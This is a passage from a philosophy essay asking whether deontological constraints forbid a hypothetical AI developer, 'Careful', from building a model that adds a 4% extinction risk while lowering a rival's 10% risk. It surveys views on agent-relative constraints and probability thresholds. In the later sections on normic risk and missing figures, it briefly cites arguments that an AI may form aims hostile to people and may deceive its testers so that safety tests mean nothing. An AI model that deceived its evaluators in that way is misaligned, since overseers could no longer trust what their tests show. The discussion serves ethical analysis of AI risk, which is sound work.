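Dougherty also proposes an agent-neutral constraint, which gives everyone the aim that nobody kill, even to prevent more killings. The aim that there be fewer killings is also shared, but it favours killing when that would prevent more killings. So a constraint can be agent-neutral and still forbid A to kill the stranger.

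Bruns thinks Dougherty's version fails in a more complicated case. A villain has sent a trolley towards five people. Bruce could stop it by pushing one man in front of it. If he doesn't, his assistant Robin will push two. Someone will kill to prevent killings whatever Bruce does, so the shared aim cannot be fully achieved, and he would come closest to it by pushing the one man. But defenders of constraints want to say that he should not. It seems that Bruce must put his own conduct first after all, which would make the constraint agent-relative. Cox and Hammerton (2021), in *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints*, likewise argue that Setiya's proposal fails to capture features of constraints.

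Bruns thinks hyperinviolability solves the problem. On this view, Bruce ought to stop Robin if he can, but he could do so only by killing a man whose standing rules that out. Bruce can accept this without thinking that his own killings matter more than other people's. It is debatable whether this theory is truly agent-neutral or is agent-relative with a different explanation, since in practice it requires each agent to refrain from killing even when more killings by others will follow.

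For A and for Careful, then, it matters little whether we call the constraint agent-relative. It matters more for third parties. Suppose a government could stop Careful from building. If the constraint is agent-relative, that constraint alone gives the government no reason to do so. If everyone shares the constraint and it covers Careful's act, the government has some reason to step in, even though this would put the risk back up to 10%. Bruns allows that other reasons can outweigh this one. In one of his cases, a man has already been pushed into the path of a boulder, where his body will shield five others, and Barbara could still pull him clear. Bruns allows defenders of constraints to say that she should not pull him clear.

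### When the same people bear both risks

Careful endangers only people whom it also makes safer, and this weakens most of the explanations above. Until now, we could mostly treat it as if it endangered some people to protect others.

Each person takes on a 4% risk from Careful's entry and avoids a larger one, so Nozick's point about separate persons does not count against Careful. The entry is more like a trip to the dentist, Nozick's own example of a pain that people accept to avoid a worse one. Setiya's principle concerns harm to one person that benefits others, and Bruns defines hyperinviolability by what people may not do to protect a greater number of others. Neither applies directly here, because the people put at risk are the same people who are protected.

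Kamm's reply to Kagan does not help here either. She could discount the two people's claim to rescue because it depended on there being two of them. But if only one person were left alive, Careful's entry would still lower that person's risk from 10% to 6.9%. So in this case each person is worth saving when considered individually, as Kamm required. A permission to endanger people for their own protection slightly expands what others may do to them, but it is hard to see how it demeans them.

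Preston-Roedder's account, which grounds constraints in trust, suggests the same conclusion. He thinks people should act so that others can deal with them without fear, and that this lack of fear is appropriate when dealing with someone does not raise your total risk of harm. A thief fails this test because you are more likely to lose something when he is around. Careful passes because everyone's total risk goes down.

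A case that resembles Bruns's lottery tests how far such reasoning can go. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* uses it to summarise a paper by Kacper Kowalczyk. A train is about to kill two people, and you can stop it by pushing a third off a bridge. All three are inside suitcases, so nobody knows who is where. Each has a two-in-three chance of dying if you do nothing and a one-in-three chance if you push. Pushing is therefore best for each of them, as far as anyone can tell, but it also kills someone in just the way that the constraint forbids.

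A defender can reply that your ignorance doesn't change what happens. Whoever opens the suitcases will find that one particular person died so that two others could live, and the person who died can object to the exchange. If this reply succeeds, better odds for everyone do not always answer a complaint. But the reply doesn't apply to Careful. Either everyone survives or everyone dies, so nobody can say that Careful killed them to save someone else.

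People can still object that Careful might kill them when they would otherwise have lived. If Careful's AI fails independently of whether Rival's would have failed if Careful had stayed out, the chance of this is 4% × 90%, or 3.6%. People do not lose their protection against being killed because they were already in danger. McMahan (2018) holds that killing an innocent bystander cannot be justified as the lesser evil, except perhaps when the bystander would unavoidably die soon in any case. In the example, people have a 90% chance of surviving if Careful stays out, so they are far from meeting that exception.

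*A Paradox for Weak Deontology* (2009) makes it harder to rest a complaint on the added risk alone. It argues that if harming one person for another's greater benefit is wrong, two acts can each be wrong but permissible in combination. Suppose one act raises Mia's risk of death by one percentage point and lowers Tom's by two, and a second act raises Tom's by one and lowers Mia's by two. Each act alone endangers one person for the other's sake, but together they leave both people a point safer, and neither has much to complain about. If a harm can stop being objectionable because another act makes up for it, it would be strange to judge Careful's 4% while ignoring the seven points that the same act removes.

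The complaint remains because the person did not consent. On Burri's view, rights protect people's interests and also give people a say. *What We Owe to Ourselves* (Muñoz 2019) makes a similar point about kidneys. You have a right to your kidney, so a stranger's greater need does not permit anyone to take it against your will, though you can waive the right by agreeing. The same seems true when the benefit would go to you. A surgeon wrongs a competent adult who has refused an operation by performing it anyway, even if it improves his chance of survival.

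Careful has not asked the eight billion people whom its AI would endanger, and some of them would surely refuse. But the comparison with surgery is imperfect, because the surgeon is certain to cut into the patient's body, whereas Careful's AI will probably never harm anyone. A right to decide about your own body does not obviously give you a veto over every act that affects your chance of dying. If it did, any pedestrian could forbid all driving. Also, when a patient refuses surgery, nobody operates, but people who refuse Careful's risk get Rival's, to which they have not consented either.

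The remaining objection is mostly that Careful is deciding on everyone's behalf. That gives Careful a reason to seek approval from governments or the public where it can, and gives others a reason to resent it if it does not try. But it is a much weaker reason to forbid Careful to build than the stranger's objection to being shot is to forbid the shooting.

### Whether people should hope that Careful builds

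A general challenge to constraints becomes sharper in this case. Chappell (2022), in *Preference and Prevention*, argues that if a constraint matters, people should generally want agents to respect it, and that this creates a problem. *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) sets out the argument using four outcomes. In each, five people are about to commit one murder apiece, and a sixth person, the protagonist, may kill someone too.

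- *Five Killings*: the protagonist does nothing, and five victims die.
- *One Killing to Prevent Five*: the protagonist kills one person and so saves the five.
- *Failed Prevention*: the protagonist kills one person to save the five, but they die as well.
- *Six Killings*: the protagonist kills someone for fun, and all six victims die.

Someone who wants the constraint respected must prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five. Everyone should vastly prefer One Killing to Prevent Five to Failed Prevention, because five more people die in the latter. Failed Prevention is no worse than Six Killings, since the same number die and the protagonist meant well. Five Killings therefore ranks highest and Six Killings lowest, yet they differ by only one ordinary murder. The difference between a successful rescue and a failed one must then matter less than one murder, although five lives depend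 on it. Chappell concludes that people who want constraints respected cannot take killing as seriously as they claim.

Setiya had already noticed that his view has a similar implication, that two unrelated murders are preferable to One Killing to Prevent Five. He defended this by saying that once five people will die unless someone wrongfully kills to save them, the situation is already as bad as if they were going to die, and another killing only makes it worse. Chappell replies that saving the five would then achieve very little, which is hard to accept.

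Another reply is that these preferences do not belong on a single scale. Before the protagonist acts, people can want him to leave the one victim alone because he owes that to the victim. Once he has killed, they can want the rescue to succeed as strongly as five lives deserve. Chappell's argument requires that the strengths of the two preferences can be added together, and it is not obvious that they can when the preferences rest on such different grounds. The drawback of this reply is that anyone who accepts it must give up a simple ranking of how things might turn out.

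The easiest reply is that bystanders may hope for the wrong act. In the discussion below *The Cost of Constraints*, one reader who believes in constraints prefers One Killing to Prevent Five because, on this reader's view, an outcome can contain more wrongdoing and still be less bad. This preference is quite natural if constraints are agent-relative, because A's special reason not to kill the stranger is then A's alone. People can hope that a lawyer bungles the defence of a dangerous client without thinking that the lawyer ought to. *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021) rejects the proposal that agents and bystanders should have different preferences. Chappell also asks why the protagonist should care about avoiding "wrongness" if everyone rightly wants him to go ahead. One answer, suggested by the lawyer example, is that a duty owed to a particular person can bind you whatever others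 hope for.

This position seems to be common. *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote* calls it the quiet view and reports that one leading journal rejected the paper as uninteresting on the grounds that all contemporary deontologists held the view. The post concludes that people with this view should at least not obstruct policies that they think wrong but ought to hope for.

We can apply Chappell's argument to Careful's case using probabilities. If Careful stays out, the total risk is 10%. If Careful builds and Rival changes nothing, the total risk is 1 − (0.96 × 0.90), or 13.6%, so a reckless launch that doesn't make Rival safer adds 3.6 percentage points. If the launch does make Rival safer, the total risk is 6.9%, which is 6.7 points lower than if it doesn't. Anyone who wants Careful to stay out would have to treat that 6.7-point difference as less important than the 3.6-point increase.

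There are also no disinterested bystanders. Everyone who might hope that Careful respects the constraint is more likely to die if it does. It is very hard to maintain that they ought to prefer a 10% chance of dying to a 6.9% chance, so a defender who thinks Careful should stay out more or less has to accept the quiet view. On that view, it would be wrong for Careful to build, but everyone alive could reasonably hope that it does.

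The table shows what each explanation implies. In it, "risk to others" means a risk to some people that prevents a larger risk to different people.

| Explanation | Killing one to prevent more killings | Risk to others | Risk that lowers the same people's total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick: no using people as a means | Forbidden | Forbidden if endangering someone is the means, as with the revolver; not if the danger is a side effect | Not forbidden to Careful, which uses nobody |
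| Nagel: no aiming at evil | Forbidden | Doubtful for the revolver; not forbidden if the danger is a side effect | Not forbidden to Careful |
| Kamm: inviolability | Forbidden | Forbidden above some level, probably less strictly for side effects | Little basis for forbidding it, since each person gains |
| Setiya: people should not want others to do it either | Forbidden, and bystanders should want it not to happen | The same, wherever imposing the risk is wrong | Not covered, because nobody suffers for the benefit of others |
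| Bruns: hyperinviolability | Forbidden, and others have reason to prevent it | Forbidden if endangering people wrongs them | Not covered by the definition, which concerns protecting others |
| Preston-Roedder: being worthy of trust | Forbidden | Permitted if necessary and proportionate | Permitted |
| Burri: each person's say over what happens to them | Forbidden | Forbidden, with exceptions | An objection to the lack of consent remains |

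## How probability enters a constraint

Someone who accepts a constraint against killing still needs a rule for acts that may or may not kill. Philosophers have mainly discussed three:

- The *zero-risk rule* forbids an act if there is any chance that it violates the constraint.
- The *threshold rule* forbids an act if the chance of a violation is above some level, *t*.
- The *multiplying rule* gives a violation a fixed weight and multiplies that weight by the chance that the act is a violation. It forbids the act if the result is greater than the good the act can be expected to do.

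The multiplying rule matters most here because it lets us use simple arithmetic to determine whether an agent-relative constraint extends to risk. But many deontologists would reject the rule because it allows enough good to outweigh any violation.

### Constraints that no amount of good can outweigh

Some deontologists think that certain constraints are absolute, so that no amount of good could justify violating them. Huemer (2010) calls this structure lexical priority, meaning that one consideration outweighs any amount of another. He argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that theories with this structure cannot deal with risk.

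One of his examples is Elizabeth Anscombe's view that it is always wrong knowingly to punish an innocent person. If this means that a court must be certain of a defendant's guilt, it can never punish anyone. The zero-risk rule about killing is just as demanding, since it would rule out even driving a car. If the prohibition instead applies only when the court is certain that the defendant is innocent, it will almost never apply, and the theory becomes irrelevant to real decisions.

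A threshold avoids both extremes but leads to a paradox, because two acts can each carry a risk just below *t* while their combined risk exceeds it. The theory then permits each act, whether or not the agent performs the other, but forbids doing both.

An absolutist might reply that the constraint covers only intended harm, and that people can be certain of what they intend. Huemer answers with a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The pilot says he never intended to harm innocent people in particular, since the plan would have worked equally well if everyone in the city had been a soldier. To condemn him, the absolutist has to say that intending harm to people one has good reason to think innocent is enough to violate the constraint, and must then say how probable their innocence has to be.

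Other defenders apply the threshold to each possible victim separately. Suppose the rule is that nobody may face more than a 10% risk of wrongful death. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war in one of three ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can bomb a building containing 500 people, with a 10% chance that all of them are innocent. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. The rule forbids only the shooting, which is plainly the least bad of the three.

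Under a threshold rule, whether Careful may build depends on whether 4% is above *t*. If it is, the rule would forbid Careful from building even if Rival's AI were certain to kill everyone.

Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute constraints. If an agent has a reason of weight *W* against an act that is sure to violate a constraint, the agent has a reason of weight *p* × *W* against an act that has a probability *p* of violating it. Constraints can still be very strong on this view, but enough good can outweigh them.

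### Why the probability cancels out

Suppose an agent's own killing weighs *w* times as much as a killing by someone else that the agent could prevent. Then *w* is 1 if the constraint is agent-neutral, meaning that everyone should aim for fewer killings, and greater than 1 if it is agent-relative. Portmore describes a constraint against breaking promises in roughly this way. People should care how many promises anyone breaks, but give more weight to those they break themselves. So a person may not break a promise to prevent two similar breaches by others, but might be permitted to break one to prevent a thousand.

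Now suppose A can prevent *n* killings by killing one person. The killing counts *w* against the act, and the killings it prevents count *n* in its favour. The act is wrong when

*w* > *n*.

Next, replace every killing with a chance *p* of a killing. A's act now counts *pw* against it, and the risks it prevents count *pn* in its favour. The act is wrong when

*pw* > *pn*,

and dividing both sides by *p* gives *w* > *n* again. In the revolver case *p* is one in six and *n* is five, so A may not pull the trigger if *w* is above 5. That is exactly the condition under which A may not kill one person to prevent five killings.

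So on the multiplying rule, the constraint against imposing risk is as agent-relative as the constraint against killing. The rule makes small risks easier to justify by ordinary benefits, such as getting to work on time, because *pw* shrinks as *p* does. But the weight of preventing other people from imposing similar risks shrinks at the same rate, so it is no easier to justify imposing a risk in order to prevent theirs. Anyone who thinks that uncertainty alone makes the constraint agent-neutral has to reject the rule.

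The chances on the two sides need not be equal. Careful adds a 4% risk of its own and takes seven percentage points off Rival's. The number of people alive multiplies both sides and drops out. The rule therefore forbids Careful to build when

4*w* > 7, or *w* > 1.75.

(This counts expected violations, so it treats the small chance that both AIs fail as two killings of everyone. Attributing the deaths to only one of the two developers in that case raises the figure to at most about 1.8.)

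This threshold is low, since anyone who thinks that A may not kill one stranger to prevent two killings must set *w* above 2, and with the same *w* the rule forbids Careful to build. A defender of the rule could avoid that result only by saying that the deaths Careful risks causing weigh less than the one A would cause. One reason to say so is that those deaths would be side effects, and another is that Careful makes the people it endangers safer. But both reasons would apply just as well if the deaths were certain, so the uncertainty is not what helps Careful.

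### What an absolute constraint can and cannot do

The multiplying rule will not satisfy absolutists, and they have some room to resist Huemer's argument. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, sets out conditions that a good theory of risky acts should meet and proves which kinds of absolutism can meet them. In plain words, the conditions are:

- Every act with any moral significance is either permissible or impermissible, and never both.
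- Some acts are permissible even though they might violate a constraint.
- Some acts are absolutely forbidden even though they might not violate one.
- Morally equivalent acts get the same verdict, so it makes no difference whether we describe someone's conduct as one plan or as a series of steps.
- If two acts do equal good and one is less wrongful, a person who has to choose between them may do only the less wrongful one.

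Lee-Stronach shows that no absolutist theory can meet all of these conditions if it judges each act only by that act's possible results and their chances, regardless of the alternatives. A theory with a fixed threshold is of this kind. Suppose *t* is 3%, and a driver whose brakes have failed can steer left, with a 6% chance of killing a pedestrian, or right, with a 4% chance. The theory forbids both, although the driver should obviously steer right. Such a theory also conflicts with the condition about equivalent acts, because small permissible risks can add up to a forbidden one. The proof of this second conflict also assumes that each morally relevant feature of an act counts for the same amount whatever other features the act has.

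The same assumption creates a problem for theories that do compare alternatives. If each feature counts independently and agents should maximise expected moral value, there can be no absolute constraint. Each further person who benefits adds the same amount, so the total eventually exceeds the weight of any violation. This consequence of the multiplying rule is a problem only for absolutists.

Lee-Stronach also proves that two kinds of rule can meet all five conditions and keep an absolute constraint. One ranks acts first by how well they are expected to respect the constraint, and considers the good they do only to break ties. It meets the second condition, which requires only that *some* risky act be permissible, because sometimes every option is risky. But in ordinary life this rule is nearly as strict as the zero-risk rule. If staying at home were slightly safer for others, Gary, a man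 with an absolute duty not to kill, could not drive even a very safe car to work (Barrington 2022, *Deontological decision theory*), and would presumably have to stay at home until he starved.

The other rule puts a ceiling on the value of doing good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives an example in which saving lives is worth at most 100 units, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. The agent may then never save others through an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but may take up to a 10% risk of killing one if that saves enough people.

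With this ceiling and these figures, A may not kill one person, however many killings that would prevent. But A may expose one person to a 5% risk of death, which counts 50 units against the act, to protect a large enough crowd in which each person separately faces a 5% risk. Protecting the crowd is worth nearly 100 units because it is almost certain that many of them would otherwise die. An absolutist can therefore consistently hold that the constraint against imposing risk is weaker than the constraint against killing.

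Under the ceiling, Careful still may not build, because a seven-point reduction in the chance that Rival kills everyone counts for at most 7 units in favor of building, while a 4% chance of killing even one person counts for 40 against it. But the ceiling would also forbid anyone to take a 4% risk of killing one person in order to cut the risk of human extinction by seven points, which is very hard to accept.

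Barrington has a similar objection. Suppose Gary will save five million lives by turning up to work, whichever car he drives. One car would save an extra life but costs a dollar more to run. If the total value of saving lives has a ceiling and five million lives nearly reach it, the extra life can be worth less than the dollar.

Lee-Stronach defends both rules by arguing that the value of doing good can depend on how one does it. If someone makes a whole society happy by torturing a child, their beneficence has little or no moral value. This explains fairly well why benefits may count for less when they come from a wrong, but not why one person's life should count for less because the agent is also saving many others.

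Barrington's own proposal drops the ceiling. Agents first discard any act that does too badly by their own duties, given the probability and severity of possible violations, and then choose the best remaining act. With an expected death toll of 320 million, Careful would surely fail this test. Because the test covers only the agent's own duties, reducing the number of people Rival is expected to kill would not help Careful pass.

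### Whether a risky act is a discounted killing

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, objects to any multiplying by probability. Multiplying makes sense for people who want as much of something as possible, as investors do. But on the kind of deontology Tenenbaum defends, a constraint forbids acts of a certain kind; it does not require people to minimize the number of killings they commit. If lying is wrong because it expresses disrespect, it does not follow that a 10% chance of lying expresses a tenth as much.

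On this view, uncertainty changes which acts a person can perform. People can usually do something intentionally only if they know that they are doing it. Suppose a man promised his wife that he would do something and, through no fault of his own, cannot remember what. He can no longer intentionally keep the promise. He can buy yogurt in case that is what he promised, but that is a different act, and he need not do it merely because buying yogurt is the most likely candidate.

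Killing someone, seriously endangering someone and exposing someone to a trivial risk are likewise different kinds of act, and each can have its own rule. Tenenbaum gives a sample set of rules that forbids killing, permits endangering a life only for a very significant good, and permits imposing trivial risks for small goods.

Tenenbaum agrees that the size of a risk matters. If a driver may not take a short cut across farmland because children sometimes play there, the short cut can't become permissible in the holidays, when more children play there. But this shows only that a greater risk is harder to justify, not that we should multiply. Tenenbaum also doubts that probability alone determines what counts as endangering someone. A poor driver who is a terrible shot might be more likely to kill a man by giving him a lift than by firing at him from ten metres away, yet only the shooting seems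 to endanger him in the morally relevant sense.

If Tenenbaum is right, the derivation above fails when it replaces *w* with *pw*, because a risk of killing is not a fraction of a killing. A deontologist could then forbid A from killing one person to prevent two killings but allow Careful to build. Tenenbaum thinks the sample rule about endangering might permit a high-speed chase to stop a murderer, and a large cut in the risk of extinction is surely just as significant a good as stopping a murderer. The objection removes one reason to expect the rule about endangering to match the rule about killing, but it does not show that the correct rule about endangering is this lenient.

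There is also some reason to treat the two constraints alike. Tenenbaum accepts that the wrong of imposing a risk is connected to the wrong of what happens if the risk comes about, and a slight doubt about whether a gun will fire should not change the verdict on shooting. Tenenbaum could say that firing a gun that is almost sure to go off still counts as killing, and that the boundary between killing and endangering is vague. But if A may use the revolver to stop the five, then somewhere along that boundary the same five shootings must become a good enough reason for A to shoot.

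### A 1% chance that a constraint exists

The multiplying rule also gives strange results when a constraint is very strong. In a 2022 blog post, Pruss imagines someone who thinks that one may not violate a constraint even to save a million lives. On the multiplying rule, a violation must then weigh more than a million deaths. This person can save ten thousand people by doing something that is probably fine, but a few morally sensitive people believe that there is a constraint against it, and the person thinks there is a 1% chance that those few are right. Since 1% of more than a million is more than ten thousand, the rule requires letting the ten thousand die, which Pruss finds very implausible.

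The same problem arises when the doubt is about facts. If killing one person had the weight of a million deaths, an ambulance driver with a one-in-100,000 chance of running someone over could not set out to save a single patient, because the risk would count as much as ten deaths.

Another of Pruss's cases bears on the derivation. A bomb has a 1% chance of working, in which case it will kill a million people. The only way to disarm it has a separate 1% chance of violating a constraint. The violation and the deaths are each a hundredth as likely as when they were certain, so the multiplying rule still forbids disarming the bomb. Yet it seems one should disarm it.

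This is a good reason not to combine the multiplying rule with an enormous weight. It has much less force against someone who sets *w* at 5 or 10 and would allow a killing to save a million people. We can test that person's view by asking whether A may impose a 1% risk of death on one stranger to stop others from imposing the same risk on each of five, but the answer is far less obvious.

Pruss suggests that a constraint forbids people to set their will against a basic good, such as an innocent person's life, and that people do this when they act despite a very likely violation, but not an unlikely one. The constraint would then allow Careful to build its AI, because the AI will probably harm nobody. But Thomson's roulette player will probably harm nobody either, and he clearly acts wrongly, so Pruss's explanation cannot cover everything that is wrong with imposing risk.

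Careful may well be unsure whether any constraint applies to it. Suppose it thinks there is a chance *c* that one does, and that *w* is 5 if so and 1 if not. If it treats moral doubt like any other doubt, the expected weight is 5*c* + (1 − *c*), or 1 + 4*c*. This is above 1.75 when *c* is above 0.1875, so a developer that gave the constraint even a 19% chance of existing should not build.

Philosophers dispute whether to treat moral doubt this way. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* handles doubts about facts and moral principles together, but uses a threshold instead of multiplying. Others deny that what people ought to do depends on their moral beliefs. If they are right, Careful's 19% is irrelevant, and what matters is whether the constraint exists.

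## Which risks are permitted: probability thresholds and reciprocity

An agent-relative constraint forbids Careful from building only if people may not ordinarily impose a 4% risk. A right against every risk would rule out driving, and even making toast, which creates a chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. So anyone who believes in a constraint against imposing risk has to say which risks are wrongful.

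David McCarthy answers that making toast does infringe the neighbour's rights, but that people may infringe rights when they have good enough reasons. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, retells McCarthy's example that if you would otherwise die, you may take a stranger's medicine without asking. That seems correct, but wanting toast is a feeble reason, and if it can justify infringing a right, the right can't be worth much. Smith, citing Fei Song, calls this the "cheapening of rights" problem.

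### A fixed probability

The obvious remedy is to set a probability threshold. On what Smith calls the High Risk Thesis, which Song's work on "high-level" risks also discusses, people have a right only against risks above that threshold. As discussed above, a fixed threshold causes problems when acts combine, and it is also hard to say where to set it. Nozick observed that the tradition of rights has no minimum for harms that are certain, since stealing even a penny or a pin violates someone's rights. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, concludes that a believer in rights has no principled way to set a minimum for probabilities either, and would have to take one from outside the theory. *Risk Ethics* adds that any such threshold would ignore the benefits of the risky activity.

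A probability threshold could be borrowed from existing limits on lethal risks. Hansson reports that the most common limits are one death per 100,000 people exposed and one per million, and that proposals above one in 10,000 are hard to find. He stresses that people's acceptance of these levels does not make them acceptable.

Smith uses two cases to show that no probability threshold can determine which risks are permitted. Suppose the limit is a one in 500,000 chance of death. A man picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which is loaded, with a single bullet in its six chambers. He spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chance that he kills her is one in 600,000, which is within the limit. Yet he has surely wronged her, just as he would have if the loaded revolver had been the only one.

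The other case, from McCarthy, is about the number of people at risk. A man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming the neighbour who shares it, or in a river, with a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. If the limit on the risk to each person is between those two figures, the pond is forbidden and the river is permitted. But if the risks are independent, using the river has about a 63% chance of harming at least one person.

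The risk to each individual still seems to matter. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a factory. The manager can send in a repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Releasing the gas means ten expected deaths instead of 0.9, but Hansson thinks a rational person might do it to avoid being unfair to the repairman. A limit on individual risk reflects this concern, though it cannot by itself settle which risks are permitted.

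None of these difficulties makes Careful's risk permissible. Careful exposes each person alive to a 4% risk, which is 400 times as high as one in 10,000 and 4,000 times as high as one in 100,000. That is above the permissible threshold, even if we don't know exactly where the threshold is.

Some real estimates are higher still. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, put the risk of an AI catastrophe at between 10% and 25% in 2023. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would not halt AI development if the chance of extinction were below 2%, which he calls his "Faust parameter", because advanced AI might save people from other dangers. Both figures concern AI development as a whole rather than one company's product, but even 2% is 200 times as high as one in 10,000.

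A limit on individual risk may even be too lenient for AI. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He gives this calculation serious weight but does not think it settles the matter, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions in other cases.

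A cut-off still doesn't account for Rival. That makes good sense for a chemical people can do without, but people are in more danger if Careful keeps within its limit by staying out.

### Whether a disaster would need explaining

Making toast and playing roulette on someone seem to differ in more than their odds. McCarthy, following Thomson, suggests that the difference is intention, because endangering someone is the point of roulette but not of making toast. Smith replies with a man whose toaster is broken and who is offered a slice of toast if he will play roulette on a stranger with one of the 100,000 revolvers. The man wants only the toast, but if he agrees, he acts hardly any better than someone who plays for the thrill. If Smith is right, Careful can't defend itself by saying that it never wanted to endanger anyone. It would do better to argue that preventing a catastrophe is not a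 trivial payoff.

Smith himself proposes that the two risks differ in how much explanation the harm would need. If the toaster starts a fatal fire, people will ask what went wrong, such as whether the wiring was faulty or why nobody put the fire out. If the roulette player kills the stranger, there is nothing to explain, however many revolvers he chose from, because the bullet had to be somewhere. Similarly, nobody needs to explain why a particular set of lottery numbers came up, although it was extremely improbable.

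To make this precise, Smith ranks possible situations from most to least normal. If the harm occurs in some of the most normal situations in which a person acts, the "normic" risk is at its highest. The further down the ranking the harm first appears, the lower the normic risk. Smith thinks people have a right against high normic risks. This explains why Russian roulette is wrong and making toast is not. It also prevents people from hiding a high risk by spreading it across many others, because if it would be normal for somebody downstream to be harmed, it must be normal for some particular person to be harmed.

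The proposal has an awkward consequence. Suppose a high fence and penalties for trespassing deter people from going to the river. An injury there would then need explaining, because someone must have climbed the fence. But if enough people live nearby, there could still be a 63% chance that somebody climbs it. Smith accepts that it may then be better to use the river than the pond, though many people would not accept this.

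Whether Careful's 4% is a high normic risk depends on its source. Suppose that Careful's training method produces an AI with dangerous aims about one time in 25, and that nobody can tell in advance when. If the AI then kills everyone, the disaster needs no special explanation, and Careful has in effect played roulette with a 25-chamber gun. Suppose instead that the AI could do harm only if several sound safeguards all failed. A catastrophe would then be more like the toaster fire. Häggström's description of the danger is closer to roulette. He argues that a highly capable AI may develop aims very different from ours unless its makers prevent it, and that they have not worked out how to do so.

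If he is right, better training could reduce Careful's risk from 10% to 4%, or even to 0.1%, without reducing its normic risk, just as adding revolvers doesn't reduce the normic risk of roulette. Normic risk alone would then give us no reason to prefer Careful's AI to Rival's, so it can't be all that matters. Smith himself thinks that both kinds of risk are real and that roulette with more revolvers may be morally preferable. He also mentions a combined view, on which people have a right against risks that are high in either sense. On that view, Careful's 4% risk would infringe people's rights even if its safeguards made a disaster abnormal, provided 4% counts as a high probability.

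Smith tentatively suggests that normalcy matters because it affects responsibility. If a gas leak turns a toaster fire into a fatal one, the person making toast is not fully responsible for the death, whereas the roulette player would be fully responsible for a death he caused. Similarly, Careful would be fully responsible if its own AI killed people in one of the normal ways, but not if Rival's AI did. If the right tracks responsibility in this way, it gives each agent a special concern with the risks it creates, which is a reason to think the right is agent-relative.

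### Deciding without reliable figures

In real life, Careful would not know that its risk was 4%. Burri thinks that people can rarely put a number on the risks they impose. In her example, a person is deciding whether to walk a pit bull called Faustus. National statistics might show one serious accident per million hours of dog walking. But Faustus belongs to a breed that people consider dangerous and lives in a crowded area, though he is good-natured and nearly always on a leash. Nobody has measured how much each of these factors changes the risk. His owner could spend months on research, make up numbers for the factors, or use the national average, which ignores them. Burri thinks that even an ideally conscientious statistician would often decline to give a figure. If walking a dog were permissible only when the risk was below a certain number, it would often be indeterminate whether people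 may do it.

Careful is in a worse position, because there are no past cases from which to estimate the chance that an AI will kill everyone. Testing can't supply a reliable figure either. Häggström points out that no finite set of tests covers every situation an AI will meet, and that an AI capable of deceiving its testers can make the results useless. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

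We may be able to tell that a risk is too high without putting a figure on it. Burri describes Lisa, an experienced handler who walks a friendly Labrador on a leash in the countryside. Lisa can be confident that her risk is no higher than average, because everything about her case supports this. Similarly, someone might have no idea whether Careful's risk is 1% or 10% and still be sure that it is above one in 10,000.

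Careful's defence needs more than that, because Careful lowers the total risk only if it adds less than it takes away from Rival, and both amounts are guesses. Careful would also be judging its own product against a competitor's, and it may be biased in the same way as the many dog owners who, Burri remarks, are convinced that their own dog would never attack anyone.

She suggests that people should generally follow their society's rules of due care where those rules are defensible. Rules are defensible if the available data show that they keep the overall risk low enough and that no similarly effective rules would restrict people less. In particular cases, though, even defensible rules can require too much or too little. A retired police dog handler may skip a compulsory course for beginners. A novice should not adopt an aggressive pit bull that could easily overpower him, even if he always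 keeps it on a leash as the law requires.

Burri offers this only for activities that society already regulates sensibly. It fits dogs and cars, where we can learn from many small accidents whether the rules work. We could not test rules for preventing human extinction this way, so Careful can't settle the question just by pointing out that it has followed them.

### Risks that agents can control

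Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, sorts risks by weighing the rights of the people in danger against the freedom of those who endanger them, rather than by setting a numerical limit. He calls a risk a "risk to freedom" if people may generally take it because a ban would restrict them too much. Some of these risks involve only minor harm or harm that money can put right, such as spilling coffee on a borrowed book. Others, such as attentive driving, could kill someone, but the agent can control them by taking care. If the driver stops paying attention, the same journey becomes a "risk to well-being", which people may not impose without a special justification.

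Risks that could harm a great many people at once are also risks to well-being, even if they appear controllable. Careful's AI poses such a risk, however good its safeguards are. Steigleder recognises three kinds of justification.

People can consent to the risk, but Careful hasn't asked them.

More urgent rights can also take priority over less urgent ones. Steigleder thinks a very good chance of saving many people, or even one, could conceivably justify giving others a smaller chance of serious harm, but only in emergencies. He is cautious even then, and holds that a father rushing his badly injured child to hospital may break the speed limit only as far as he can control the extra danger.

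The remaining justification, which Steigleder calls "normative inevitability", suits Careful best. People may impose a risk if doing so helps prevent greater risks that cannot be prevented without taking some risk. Criminal courts, for example, will sometimes convict the innocent, but everyone's rights are safer with courts than without them. Steigleder insists that everyone affected must end up better protected, so nobody may endanger one group merely to make another safer. Careful meets that condition. On this point his theory is not agent-relative in the way the killing case suggests, because preventing a larger risk by someone else counts in Careful's favour, provided that the same people benefit.

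Careful still has trouble meeting the rest of the test. Steigleder is mainly concerned with whole social practices and judges whether a risk is inevitable by the options society has. Careful may have no way to reduce the danger except by building, but a government might be able to stop Rival. Steigleder also expects the community to insure people against the risks it allows, which it can't do if its members are all dead. Although he favours doing too much rather than too little to reduce catastrophic risks, he makes an exception for measures that carry catastrophic risks themselves, as Careful's plan does.

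### Reciprocal risks

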